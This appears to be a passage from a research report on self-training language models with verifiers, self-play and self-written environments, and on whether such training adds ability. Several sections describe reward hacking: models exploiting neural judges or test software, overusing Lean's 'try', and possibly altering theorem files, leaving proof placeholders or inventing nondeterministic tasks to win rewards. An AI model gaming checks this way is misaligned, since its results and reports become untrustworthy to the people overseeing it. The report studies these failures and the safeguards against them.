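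They then used the judge's feedback to train a version of the model that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. Its first-attempt score rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard mathematics problems and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest. Continuing ordinary RLVR for just as long brought no gain.

A recipient that has only unlabelled problems can't use any of this, because the judge learns from reference solutions and the answering model's rewards depend on known answers. In one variant, the untrained model gave itself feedback without reference solutions, but the rewards still depended on known answers. The method could help a recipient that has some solved problems, such as textbook exercises, and many unsolved ones. Since the judge worked on new problems without references, it might also be able to filter answers for training, though Wu and Raghunathan didn't test that use.

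### Factual knowledge

Self-judging helps least on factual questions. Song and colleagues tested it on a set of these, Natural Questions, and found gaps of less than one point for Qwen-2 models of every size. Even the 72B model, which answered 41% of the questions correctly, gained almost nothing from judging its own answers.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognize a correct statement of a fact before they could produce the fact, and they kept this ability longer when they were later trained on other material. The researchers found a similar difference in commercial models. When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but when asked to judge scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of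 false ones.

The researchers supplied the statements in these tests, but in self-training a model has to write the correct answer before it can accept it. If GPT 5.4 gave the right score in half of its attempts at every game, filtering at those rates would make the training set 87% correct. But if it always gave the right score for half of the games and never did for the rest, filtering would only remove wrong answers and teach it no new scores. A model's own wrong answers may also look more plausible to it than false scores chosen by researchers. Davidson and colleagues didn't test self-training, so the near-zero gaps on Natural Questions are more direct evidence.

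The commercial models could neither produce nor recognize facts that had appeared too rarely in training, such as old lottery numbers. Longer reasoning didn't meaningfully improve recall or the overall accuracy of their verdicts, which makes sense because lottery numbers can't be worked out by reasoning.

Recipients of an older model would have particular trouble with facts that have changed since it was trained. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact in the training text, the models began to give the new answer but often kept accepting the old one. A recipient would need recent documents to update the model, and a judge that accepts both versions couldn't reliably remove the outdated one from the training data.

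## Experiments with an outside checker

*Goedel-Prover* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used one theorem-proving model to train a better one. The researchers started with DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, then the best open model for writing whole proofs in Lean. It tried 16 times to prove each theorem in a large set, and Lean checked the attempts. The researchers kept one valid proof per theorem and fine-tuned the older prover's base model on these proofs. A recipient that held a served model's weights would be in much the same position as these researchers.

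They then continued with expert iteration for eight rounds in all, retraining the base model in each round on every proof found so far. The table shows what share of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a set of school competition problems, each prover solved.

| Prover | 32 attempts | 3,200 attempts | 25,600 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| Goedel-Prover | 57.6% | 62.7% | 64.7% |

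Goedel-Prover solved almost as many problems with 32 attempts as the older prover did with 25,600. When both had 25,600 attempts, Goedel-Prover solved about 15 more. This comparison does not establish whether those 15 reflect new ability or whether the older prover would also have solved them with more attempts.

The improvement was mostly on problems like those in the training set. On ProofNet, whose problems come from undergraduate textbooks, the new prover scored 15.2% and the older one 16.0%. The miniF2F gain may also be slightly inflated. Some miniF2F problems come from the American competitions AMC and AIME, which also supplied some of the training problems, so the prover may have trained on reworded versions of a few test problems.

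### What else went into Goedel-Prover

After the first round, the provers in the series wrote the new proofs themselves, but the project used a lot of outside material:

- 1.78 million theorem statements in Lean. About 140,000 came from an existing collection called Lean Workbook. Language models translated the rest from some 928,000 ordinary mathematics problems, most of them from exams, competitions and forums.
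- Two translation models, both built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. One learned from Lean Workbook and the other from 170,000 translations by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
- A larger Qwen model, which judged whether each translation matched the original problem.
- About 104,000 training examples from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, from the sixth round on.

Generating proofs and training the model took modest computing power. At full size, generating proofs took 64 Nvidia H100 chips six hours per round, and each training pass took four of them about 12 hours. Eight rounds with two passes each would therefore need fewer than 4,000 chip-hours, or about 20 days on one machine with eight chips. That total excludes checking the proofs, for which Lean ran on 8,000 ordinary processors for ten hours per round.

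Adding new statements increased the number of proofs much more than running more rounds did. In rounds four to six, the set of translated statements stayed at 882,000, and the number with proofs rose only from 426,000 to 443,000. When the researchers expanded the set to 1.64 million for round seven, the number with proofs rose to 888,000. Extra rounds did help on harder material. On Lean Workbook, which stayed the same size throughout, the number of solved statements rose from 20,600 to 29,700 by round eight. Some of that increase probably came from the additional attempts in each round, which would have produced more proofs even if the prover had not improved.

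Claude's contribution is harder to assess. When Lin and colleagues trained the last prover only on statements from the translator that had not learned from Claude, it scored 56.5% on miniF2F instead of 57.6%. But its training proofs came from the round-seven prover, which had already learned from statements in Claude's style, so this test doesn't show how the project would have gone without Claude.

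A stronger general model helped little with the proofs themselves. OpenAI's o1-preview outlined proofs, and the older prover filled in the steps. Together they solved 76 of 244 practice problems, but the older prover had solved all but one of those on its own.

### Formal provers in 2026

General models have since overtaken these specialized provers. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5 Lean tools and let it delegate parts of a proof to copies of itself, using more than 300 copies for the hardest proofs. Without further training, it solved 99.6% of miniF2F and all six problems from the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also proved 669 of 672 problems on PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, whereas Goedel-Prover had topped that leaderboard in April 2025 with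 seven of 644.

Fable 5 is one of the two models that the US government briefly withheld from foreigners in June 2026. A recipient that had repeated the Goedel-Prover project in 2025 would have improved on its served model but still been far behind the frontier 18 months later. But if the recipient were eventually served a model as strong as Fable 5 under an agreement, it would get near-perfect scores on these tests without training anything. It would also need the surrounding software, and Ganguly and colleagues didn't test how well the model does without it.

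Harder tasks remain. The same system proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements about the behavior of real programs, with 30 minutes for each.

### Reinforcement learning with an answer key

Most mathematics problems have no Lean statement, but many have a known answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used such answers to train R1-Zero. DeepSeek started with the base model of DeepSeek-V3, a very large language model, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a regularly updated survey, the rewards came from fixed rules that compared final answers with the known answers, ran code, and checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right markers.

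DeepSeek chose not to use a neural network as a judge because it had found that a model can learn to exploit one during long training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the project, reports that the model's single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and that a majority vote among the trained model's answers scored 86.7%. During training, the model began to reason at greater length and recheck its steps without being programmed to.

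The gain would look smaller to a recipient, who would start from a served model that has normally been through post-training already. The finished DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek was already offering to users, scored 39.2% on the same exam, so R1-Zero's advantage over it was about 32 points, not 55. That is still much larger than the gains in most of the experiments with self-judged answers. The final R1 model, which also learned from examples that people had helped design, reached 79.8%.

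The method worked less well on a smaller model. A model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% after DeepSeek trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning, while a model of the same size trained to imitate R1's answers scored 72.6%. A recipient with its own small base model might therefore do better to copy a strong served model first and then try reinforcement learning.

### Self-play with programs

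Self-play is meant to replace answer keys, which eventually run out. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model sets itself three kinds of programming task: working out a program's output from its input, finding an input that gives a certain output, and writing a program that fits several input-output pairs. To set a task, the model looks at a few earlier ones and writes a new program with an input. The task is added to the training collection only if the program runs, avoids unsafe operations and gives the same output each time.

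Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, tested whether this kind of training depends more on the rule for admitting tasks or on the rule for rewarding answers. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to predict the output of Python programs that it wrote itself. The model had two roles:

- As the solver, it gave 16 answers to each task. It earned a reward either for matching the program's true output or for agreeing with its other answers.
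- As the proposer, it earned more when the solver failed more often. The researchers measured failure either against the true output or against the output that the proposer had claimed when it wrote the task.

The strict gate admitted a task to the collection only if its program ran and gave the same output twice, while the open gate admitted any task in a readable format. The researchers repeated the experiment in a very simple programming language with 15 operations, in which a program that runs always gives a single whole number. The table shows the share of correct predictions on separate test tasks.

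| Gate | Solver rewarded for | Proposer's tasks scored against | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| Strict | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Strict | Agreement | True output | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Strict | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Open | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Open | True output | Claimed output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
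| Open | Agreement | True output | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Open | Agreement | Claimed output | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In the Python experiments, every run with the strict gate improved and every run with the open gate collapsed, regardless of the reward. When rewarded for agreement among its answers, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, whether or not it was correct. Within about 200 steps, its answers agreed almost perfectly but were almost never correct.

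Rewarding the true output failed for a different reason. The proposer began to write programs whose output varied from run to run or depended on how the computer displays decimals. Such programs have no stable right answer to learn, so the reward stops being useful.

In the simple language, which rules out such programs, the two runs with true rewards stayed near their starting score even with an open gate, but the runs that rewarded agreement still got worse. This supports the explanation that ambiguous tasks ruined the true reward in Python, while rewarding agreement can fail even when every task has a clear answer. The improvements in the simple language are less certain, because each score is based on only 150 test questions and a difference of eight points could be chance.

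Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough to keep self-play stable. Their model reached 0.67 in Python without any reward for correct answers. But Shafayat and colleagues found that training with a similar agreement reward collapsed on competition problems that needed no such gate. The strict-gate runs lasted at most 700 steps, so the gate may only delay the same failure. Some of the initial jump from 0.14 may also come from the base model learning how to present its answers.

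The gate doesn't have to leak much to do damage. Pu and colleagues let in a fixed percentage of the programs that failed the check, with agreement as the reward:

- At 5%, the solver's agreement on training tasks began to outrun its accuracy, but the test score barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668.
- At 20%, the test score was still 0.651.
- At 40%, it was 0.004. A broader average that included other programming tests was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so anyone watching only that average would have missed the collapse.

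In another run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then let in 5%. The score at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 when the gate stayed strict throughout. Oddly, the same leak did much more harm when it started later. Individual runs may simply vary a lot, in which case the exact thresholds mean little.

Even the best runs ran short of useful problems. Progress was fast for about 160 steps, slowed as the model reused old tasks, and stopped after about 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified for training. Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time. A recipient can therefore get reliable answers from a free Python interpreter for a while, but the served model may be unable to keep inventing suitable questions.

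### Environments that a model writes itself

Training an AI agent requires environments with a starting situation, rules for what each action changes, and a way to score the outcome, rather than just questions with answers. Building these environments by hand is expensive, so a recipient would benefit greatly if a served model could write its own.

In *SPADE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a single model write environments as Python programs and then train in them. An environment might be a deduction game or a set of simulated office tools with requests to carry out. For each one, the model also wrote a hint that suggested a strategy without giving away the answer, then attempted the environment with and without the hint.

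The model earned a reward as designer when the hint made a large difference, since this suggests the task is difficult but possible. It earned more if it succeeded without the hint about half the time. The researchers also gave it a memory of earlier environments so it could write variations on the ones it still found hard.

The main experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights that had already been post-trained. The scores below are averages over eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and puzzles.

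| Training environments | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 50.2 |
| Fixed set, written in advance by the same model | 51.4 |
| Fixed set of 400, designed by people | 53.0 |
| SPADE | 58.3 |
| SPADE without human documents | 53.5 |
| SPADE without the memory | 53.2 |
| SPADE without the memory or designer training | 40.5 |
| Fixed set, written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |

SPADE gained the most, 14 to 18 points, on three of the four puzzle tests, which most resemble the games it trained on. The two AIME scores rose by only about one point each. In a separate experiment with simulated tools, the same model gained 13.9 points on a test of multi-step tool use and 3.6 on another. Smaller models gained less from the games. The model with 4 billion weights gained 5.2 points, and the one with 8 billion gained 5.7.

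The loop still depended on outside material, because the model based its games on 15,000 human-written documents, such as textbook passages and forum posts. Without them, it kept writing similar games, and once produced the same maze task 41 times in a row. Anyone can download such documents, so needing them wouldn't be much of an obstacle for a recipient.

The checker is a more serious weakness because the model wrote the games' scoring rules itself, and a computer confirmed only that each program ran. A game with a faulty rule could pass that check and train the model to do the wrong thing. Enough of the rules were sound for training to raise test scores on these tasks, but that doesn't show that a model could write reliable scoring rules for, say, medical advice.

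The GPT-5.5 set of environments was fixed, while SPADE's kept changing as the model improved. SPADE's advantage is therefore better evidence for adapting environments during training than for having an older model write them instead of a much stronger one. Liu and colleagues also chose each variant's best version by its score on the same eight tests, which probably inflates all the variants' scores somewhat.

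*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) is a narrower study that compares the writers more directly. The researchers trained models on small simulators in which some variables affect others. A typical question is what would have happened if one variable had been different, and running the simulator gives the answer. A model built each simulator one variable at a time, because models made more mistakes when they wrote the whole program at once.

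Qwen2.5-7B wrote a set of simulators, answered questions about them and trained on its correct answers. On new simulators written by GPT-5, its score, averaged across simulator sizes from one to ten variables, rose from about 29% to 35%. Training on simulators written by GPT-5 instead raised it to about 36%, so on this task the small model's simulators were nearly as useful as those of a far stronger model. But the model still answered fewer than one in ten questions correctly on simulators with ten variables.

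Astorga and colleagues claim only "one-step bootstrapping". They didn't have the improved model write another set of simulators and train on those, so the study doesn't show whether the gain would continue.

They also compared a smaller model with GPT-5.5, this time after training the smaller model on simulators written by GPT-5, which used meaningless variable names. On new simulators of the same kind, its score rose from 14.7% to 39.2%, close to GPT-5.5's 44.7%. On simulators about medicine, it rose from 18.3% to 31.1%, far below GPT-5.5's 60.9%. A recipient could easily mistake the first result for evidence that the smaller model was catching up with the frontier.

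### Failures when the checker is right

A correct checker doesn't guarantee useful training. Lin and colleagues also trained Goedel-Prover by reinforcement learning, using Lean's check of each proof as the reward. The share of miniF2F problems it solved rose from 57.5% to 60.5% with 32 attempts per problem, but only from 62.7% to 63.1% with 3,200. During training, the average reward kept climbing, but the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts stopped rising after about 20 steps, so the model was getting more reliable on problems it could already solve.

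It also began to overuse Lean's "try" command, which attempts a step and carries on whether or not the step works. The original prover used "try" 1.5 times per proof on average, and the version trained by reinforcement learning used it 5.2 times. Another version, trained to prefer valid proofs over invalid ones, used it 10.9 times and wrote proofs that were 63% longer. Lean accepted these proofs because they were valid, but they took more work to check, and Lin and colleagues think the overuse of "try" harmed the model's reasoning.

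Software tests are easier to cheat than Lean. Ganguly and colleagues note that a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to exploit the testing software instead of writing a correct program.

A model that can edit the proof file could get past a proof checker by replacing the theorem with an easier one, leaving a gap with Lean's placeholder for missing proofs, or adding a convenient assumption. Ganguly and colleagues locked the theorem statement and had a separate program reject any proof with a placeholder or an unapproved assumption. A recipient that downloaded Lean would have to set up similar safeguards before using Lean's results as rewards.

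Training can also improve a model at first and then undo the gains. In the SPADE experiments, the versions without human documents or without the memory peaked after about 111 of 400 steps, then declined, and on some tests ended up below the untrained model. The model trained on GPT-5.5's fixed set peaked around step 175 and then declined. In each case, a recipient that judged the method by its first hundred steps would have seen steady progress and might have paid for another 300 that made the model worse.

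## Does the training add ability or make existing ability more reliable?

When training doubles a model's single-attempt score, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now solve on the first attempt problems that used to take it fifty. Researchers distinguish the two by giving the trained model and its base model the same large number of attempts. If the base model then solves as many problems as the trained one, training has made rare successes common without expanding the range of problems the model can solve.

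In an invented example, a base model succeeds in 5% of its attempts at each of 100 problems. After training, it succeeds in 60% of its attempts at 80 of them and never solves the other 20.

| Attempts per problem | Solved by the base model | Solved by the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 48 |
| 8 | 34 | 80 |
| 32 | 81 | 80 |
| 128 | almost 100 | 80 |

The trained model is nearly ten times better on the first attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 32 attempts. The test is less conclusive when the base model stays behind, because the base model might still catch up with more attempts.

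### The base model catches up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to models trained by RLVR. Most were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion weights, and one was Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The tests covered mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as attempts increased, usually somewhere in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-weight base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. On the 2024 AIME, one trained model was almost 30 points ahead with one attempt but lost its lead with more.

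Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 new competition problems. The table shows the percentage it solved.

| Training steps | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

After 150 steps, the two models were nearly tied at 256 attempts, and three of the six training algorithms tested left the trained model slightly ahead. Another 300 steps then raised the single-attempt score by three points but lowered the score at 256 attempts by more than four.

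Lists of the solved problems support the same conclusion. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, a different trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model had not solved, while the starting model solved 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning of the trained models was already present in their base models. They also show that a base model predicts the trained model's solutions quite well, which supports this conclusion, though they checked only two problems this way.

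*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary (2026)* traces the losses to problems that the base model rarely solves. These problems may be vulnerable because training often samples no correct answers to them. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a problem and training samples eight, all eight fail 92% of the time. The model then usually learns nothing from that problem, while training on easier problems keeps changing its weights. The paper treats the shrinkage as a fault that better training methods can prevent.

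### Right answers from wrong reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also reach the right answer by luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct and complete. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a trained version that Yue and colleagues had also tested. The base model again caught up when only final answers counted. When the reasoning also had to be right, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. Its lead was larger on the 2025 exam, which appeared too late to be in the base model's training data. The advantage was less clear on two other mathematics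 tests, and there was none on Minerva.

A model with 8 billion weights judged the reasoning several times for each attempt, and the researchers checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Requiring complete reasoning may penalize a base model that understands the problem but skips steps. Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky answers by reading their 7-billion-weight base model's solutions to AIME problems that it seldom solved. They found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. So lucky answers probably explain part of the base models' recovery on the AIME, but not the whole pattern.

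Wen and colleagues also prove that rewarding right answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Suppose a share *c* of attempts reason soundly, sound reasoning leads to a right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability β. The average reward is *c*α + (1 − *c*)β, so a soundly reasoned attempt beats the average by

(1 − *c*)(α − β)

Training therefore makes sound reasoning more likely. But it has to start from sound attempts the model already makes, so the proof is compatible with the view that training only reweights existing reasoning.

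### Longer training and problems the base never solved

ProRL, a 2025 Nvidia project, is the best-known evidence that training can add ability. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) describes it as running for thousands of steps on varied tasks. The training penalized the model for moving too far from a reference copy, but reset that copy during training so the model could keep changing. ProRL raised scores at every number of attempts and solved some problems that the base model never solved, including graph-coloring problems larger than those in its training set. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL researchers acknowledged some loss of reach as measured by pass@k.

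Longer training alone probably doesn't explain ProRL's result, since the range of problems the model could solve shrank as Yue and colleagues trained for longer. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model, without resets, also made their results at 128 attempts much worse. ProRL's variety of tasks or its resets may have made the difference, but Yue and colleagues tested neither.

Whether a problem counts as "never solved" also depends on the number of attempts. At the usual 95% confidence level, a model that fails a problem 64 times in a row could still have a success rate of almost 5%. After 1,024 failures, the rate could still be about 0.3%. A large training run may contain millions of attempts, enough to find and reinforce successes that a test of the base model missed.

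### STaR with an exact checker and no teacher

Strozzi looked for new ability without using any model larger than the one being trained. The model had to work out a small text-editing program from examples. For instance, if "Zoe Lee" becomes "L" and "Al Roy" becomes "R", the program should pick out the surname's initial. A computer created the tasks by writing random programs and running them on names, dates, email addresses and codes. The model saw two examples of each task, and an exact interpreter tested its program on unseen examples.

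The model was Qwen3-4B, compressed to fit on a single consumer graphics card. Strozzi first fine-tuned it on generated tasks, and the result served as the base model for the comparison. Two rounds of STaR followed, each on new tasks and without rationalization. The test had 200 easy tasks, with programs of up to three components, and 200 hard ones with up to four, one more than in training. One run gave these percentages:

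| Model and test set | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 25.5 | 46.0 | 68.0 |
| After two rounds, easy | 38.0 | 53.0 | 61.5 |
| Base, hard | 22.5 | 38.0 | 57.5 |
| After two rounds, hard | 33.0 | 46.0 | 52.5 |

The trained model scored higher than the base model with eight attempts per task, but lower with 64. Strozzi ran the whole training process four times with different random seeds, and in each run the base model solved more tasks at 64 attempts, by 6 to 13 easy tasks and 7 to 15 hard ones. Each run gained less in its second round of training than in its first. On average, the eight-attempt score on easy tasks rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second, and the score on hard tasks rose by 5.1 and then 2.8.

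The training data became more varied, rising from 2.8 to 4.1 different correct programs per solved task, while the range of the model trained on it narrowed. A recipient that monitored only the variety of its data would have missed the narrowing.

A low score does not necessarily mean that a model lacks an ability. Strozzi sorted the tasks into classes by program structure, and the model scored zero on some classes before training and above zero afterwards. But each of these classes had at most five tasks. If a model can solve 20% of the tasks in a class within eight attempts, a random sample of four tasks has a 41% chance of containing none that it can solve. When Strozzi measured the same kinds of task on larger samples, the untrained model solved between 5% and 38% of them, so it already had the abilities that training seemed to have added.

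Strozzi argues that ProRL's zero scores need the same scrutiny but did not rerun ProRL's tasks, so the argument gives reason to doubt those scores but does not refute them.

Strozzi acknowledges that the study covers only one small model, one invented programming language and two rounds of self-training, and that four runs are too few to estimate the size of the effect firmly. Each round used only its own new data, so a version that kept earlier examples might lose less range. Strozzi also suggests that the exact checker may partly explain the negative result, because it only confirms programs the model already finds and doesn't push it towards unfamiliar ones. The method had no bonus for exploration, unlike ProRL as Strozzi describes it.

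### Self-play

A model that invents its own problems might explore more widely. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) tested this with Absolute Zero, the system in which one model both writes and solves programming tasks. It compared trained versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 3 and 7 billion weights, with their base models on two programming tests and the AIME.

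The self-play models again did better with few attempts and the base models with many, but this time the base models' lead was not statistically significant. Chae and colleagues suggest that the variety of invented problems may preserve reach better than ordinary RLVR does. Alternatively, the tests may have been too small to detect a loss. Either way, self-play did not extend reach, even though the problems the model generated became harder during training.

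Chae and colleagues also argue that self-play can't reinforce a solution that the base model has zero probability of producing. Language models seldom assign a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit depends on whether the model produces a successful solution during training.

### New combinations of known skills

The clearest evidence of new ability comes from tasks that combine skills the model already has. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model individual functions that transform a string of text, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the result of another. The model then solved combinations it had not seen, including some with more than two functions. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task for which the model knew only the individual steps. Training the model to predict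 the text of the same data produced none of these results. In a post on the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that the base model catches up with the trained one only on tasks where it already does fairly well when given many attempts.

Practicing skills separately isn't enough to teach a model to combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to insert or delete items in data structures such as lists and search trees. Models trained on single operations gained little or nothing on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions. Models trained on sequences improved at them and did about as well on single operations as the models trained only on those. *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar failure to combine mathematical skills, and accuracy stayed near zero in most of its tests that required a new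 strategy.

*Select and Improve* (2026) conflicts more directly with the result of Yuan and colleagues. Reinforcement learning helped the model move from two-part problems to longer chains only if the model had already seen worked two-part examples. Without those examples, the training brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills.

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers an explanation: reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations only if the model sometimes gets a whole combination right during training. Qu taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moved the first digit to the end, and the other added three to the first digit. Each test problem required two to four operations in sequence, using both at least once. Some models also saw 100 or 300 worked examples of combinations before reinforcement learning. The table shows the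 percentage of 150 new problems solved before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model and earlier training | 1 attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, single operations only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, plus 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B, single operations only | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |

Qwen3 performed both operations perfectly but never combined them, so reinforcement learning had no successes to reward. After only 100 examples, it sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then raised its 64-attempt score by 30 points. Yue and colleagues found a different pattern, in which the base model catches up given enough attempts. With 300 examples, Qwen3 could already solve most of the problems before reinforcement learning, which mainly improved its first-attempt score.

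Qu found that before reinforcement learning began, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those rare successes were apparently enough for it to learn from. Gemma looked like an exception because it learned despite an initial test score of zero, but the test used a different and smaller set of problems.

These are toy tasks, and Qu doesn't claim that measuring separate skills predicts more than counting how often a model finds complete solutions. Still, the account makes sense of much of the disagreement. Training can't extend the range of problems a model can solve by much if the base model already solves most of them given enough attempts, but it can extend it a lot if the base model solves only a few. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that problems with no successful attempt need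 some outside structure before a model can learn from rewards.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it only for reaching the right final symbol. The harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within a 256-token limit. At the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model solved such problems within 16 attempts. It did so by merging several rules into one valid step, which it had never seen in its earlier training.

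Filtered sampling improved the model faster at first but then stopped helping. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that the model learned invalid steps that happened to occur in successful attempts. Suppose a useless step appears in three of every four successes and in eleven of every twelve failures. If a filter keeps only successes, most of the training examples will contain that step. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, where the step is more common, so training makes the step less likely. This could help explain why Strozzi's STaR rounds, which also discarded failures, didn't extend the model's reach.

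The result held for Qwen3-4B, which learned to simplify logic circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model solved 57 of 160 problems whose step-by-step solutions exceeded the token limit, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. However, the starting model solved 39 of 40 problems whose step-by-step solutions fit, so with a higher limit it might have solved many of the longer ones step by step. Training gave the model new shortcuts, but a recipient of the starting model might reach some of the same answers by raising the token limit.

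Work on ordinary mathematics is less conclusive. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion weights scored 69% after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on separate problems. For a model with 30 billion weights, the scores were 78% and 58%. These are average scores for single attempts, so they don't show what the base models could have done with hundreds of attempts. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora studied Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. They found that trained models handled more numbers and new forms of solution, but stayed unreliable on some structures.

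### Why Goedel-Prover kept its lead

Goedel-Prover, the theorem prover that Lin and colleagues built by expert iteration, seems to contradict the crossover that Yue and colleagues found. It led the older prover by 7.6 points at 32 attempts and by 6.2 points at 25,600, far beyond the range in which their base models caught up. Lean checked every proof, so lucky answers can't explain the lead.

But the older prover in this comparison was a rival model, not the base model from which Lin and colleagues trained Goedel-Prover. The rival had already been through reinforcement learning, which may have narrowed the range of theorems it could prove. Nobody in the comparison gave the base model 25,600 attempts.

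Goedel-Prover also learned from more than a million new theorem statements, whereas the studies by Yue and colleagues mostly used fixed and much smaller sets of problems. New problems can teach a model techniques that earlier problems rarely required, so Goedel-Prover's lasting lead may be due more to its data than to the training loop. Lin and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the prover, and the result was closer to the usual pattern, with almost no gain at 3,200 attempts.

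### The value of reliability to a recipient

Even if training adds no new ability, making existing ability more reliable can be a large practical gain. A model that solves a problem once in 64 attempts needs 64 attempts on average, so solving it on the first attempt every time would cut the computing needed per solution by a factor of 64. For a ministry that serves millions of users with a limited number of chips, that could determine whether it can offer a service.

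A good selector can give part of the same benefit without changing the model that writes the answers. Strozzi trained a second copy of the model to choose among programs that fitted the two visible examples. Choosing from eight attempts, this copy got 42.5% of the easy tasks right, compared with 38.0% for the self-trained model's single attempt, but this takes at least eight times as much compute per task. A recipient that trains the model should keep the original weights, since the untrained model may be the better choice for a few very hard problems that justify hundreds of attempts.

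In many uses, there is no way to check the model's answers when the user needs one. A patient who receives 64 different pieces of medical advice can't tell which one is right, so the accuracy of the model's first answer matters much more than whether any of the 64 is right.

Reliability matters even more in long tasks. If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right 70% of the time, it completes the task in about 3% of attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds in about 60%. A recipient's model could therefore complete work that the served model almost never finished, even though the served model could already do each step.

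## Training a stronger model on a weaker model's output

A recipient with its own base model can use the served model as a teacher. If the recipient's model is larger than the served model but has had less training in useful skills, it may end up stronger than its teacher. Part of that improvement may come from the teacher's output and part may be what the student could have achieved alone, and only some experiments separate the two.

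### Teachers that make different mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on records of human chess games by players rated no higher than a set limit. The models learned chess only from the moves and results in these games, without being given the rules. Models trained with limits of 1000 and 1300 reached ratings of around 1500, but the model trained with a limit of 1500 didn't exceed that rating.

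The improvement depended on a low *temperature* setting, which makes a model favor its most probable outputs. Always playing the most common move works like a vote among the players and, like sharpening, reinforces any mistake that most of them share.

The teachers therefore have to make different errors. Zhang and colleagues found that moves in common positions varied less in the games with the 1500 limit, and they suspect this is why the model trained on those games didn't improve on its teachers. They also stress that voting removes errors and isn't evidence that a model can find solutions human experts can't.

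Voting among one served model's answers can't remove its habitual errors. Several served models from different developers would make better teachers if their habitual errors differed.

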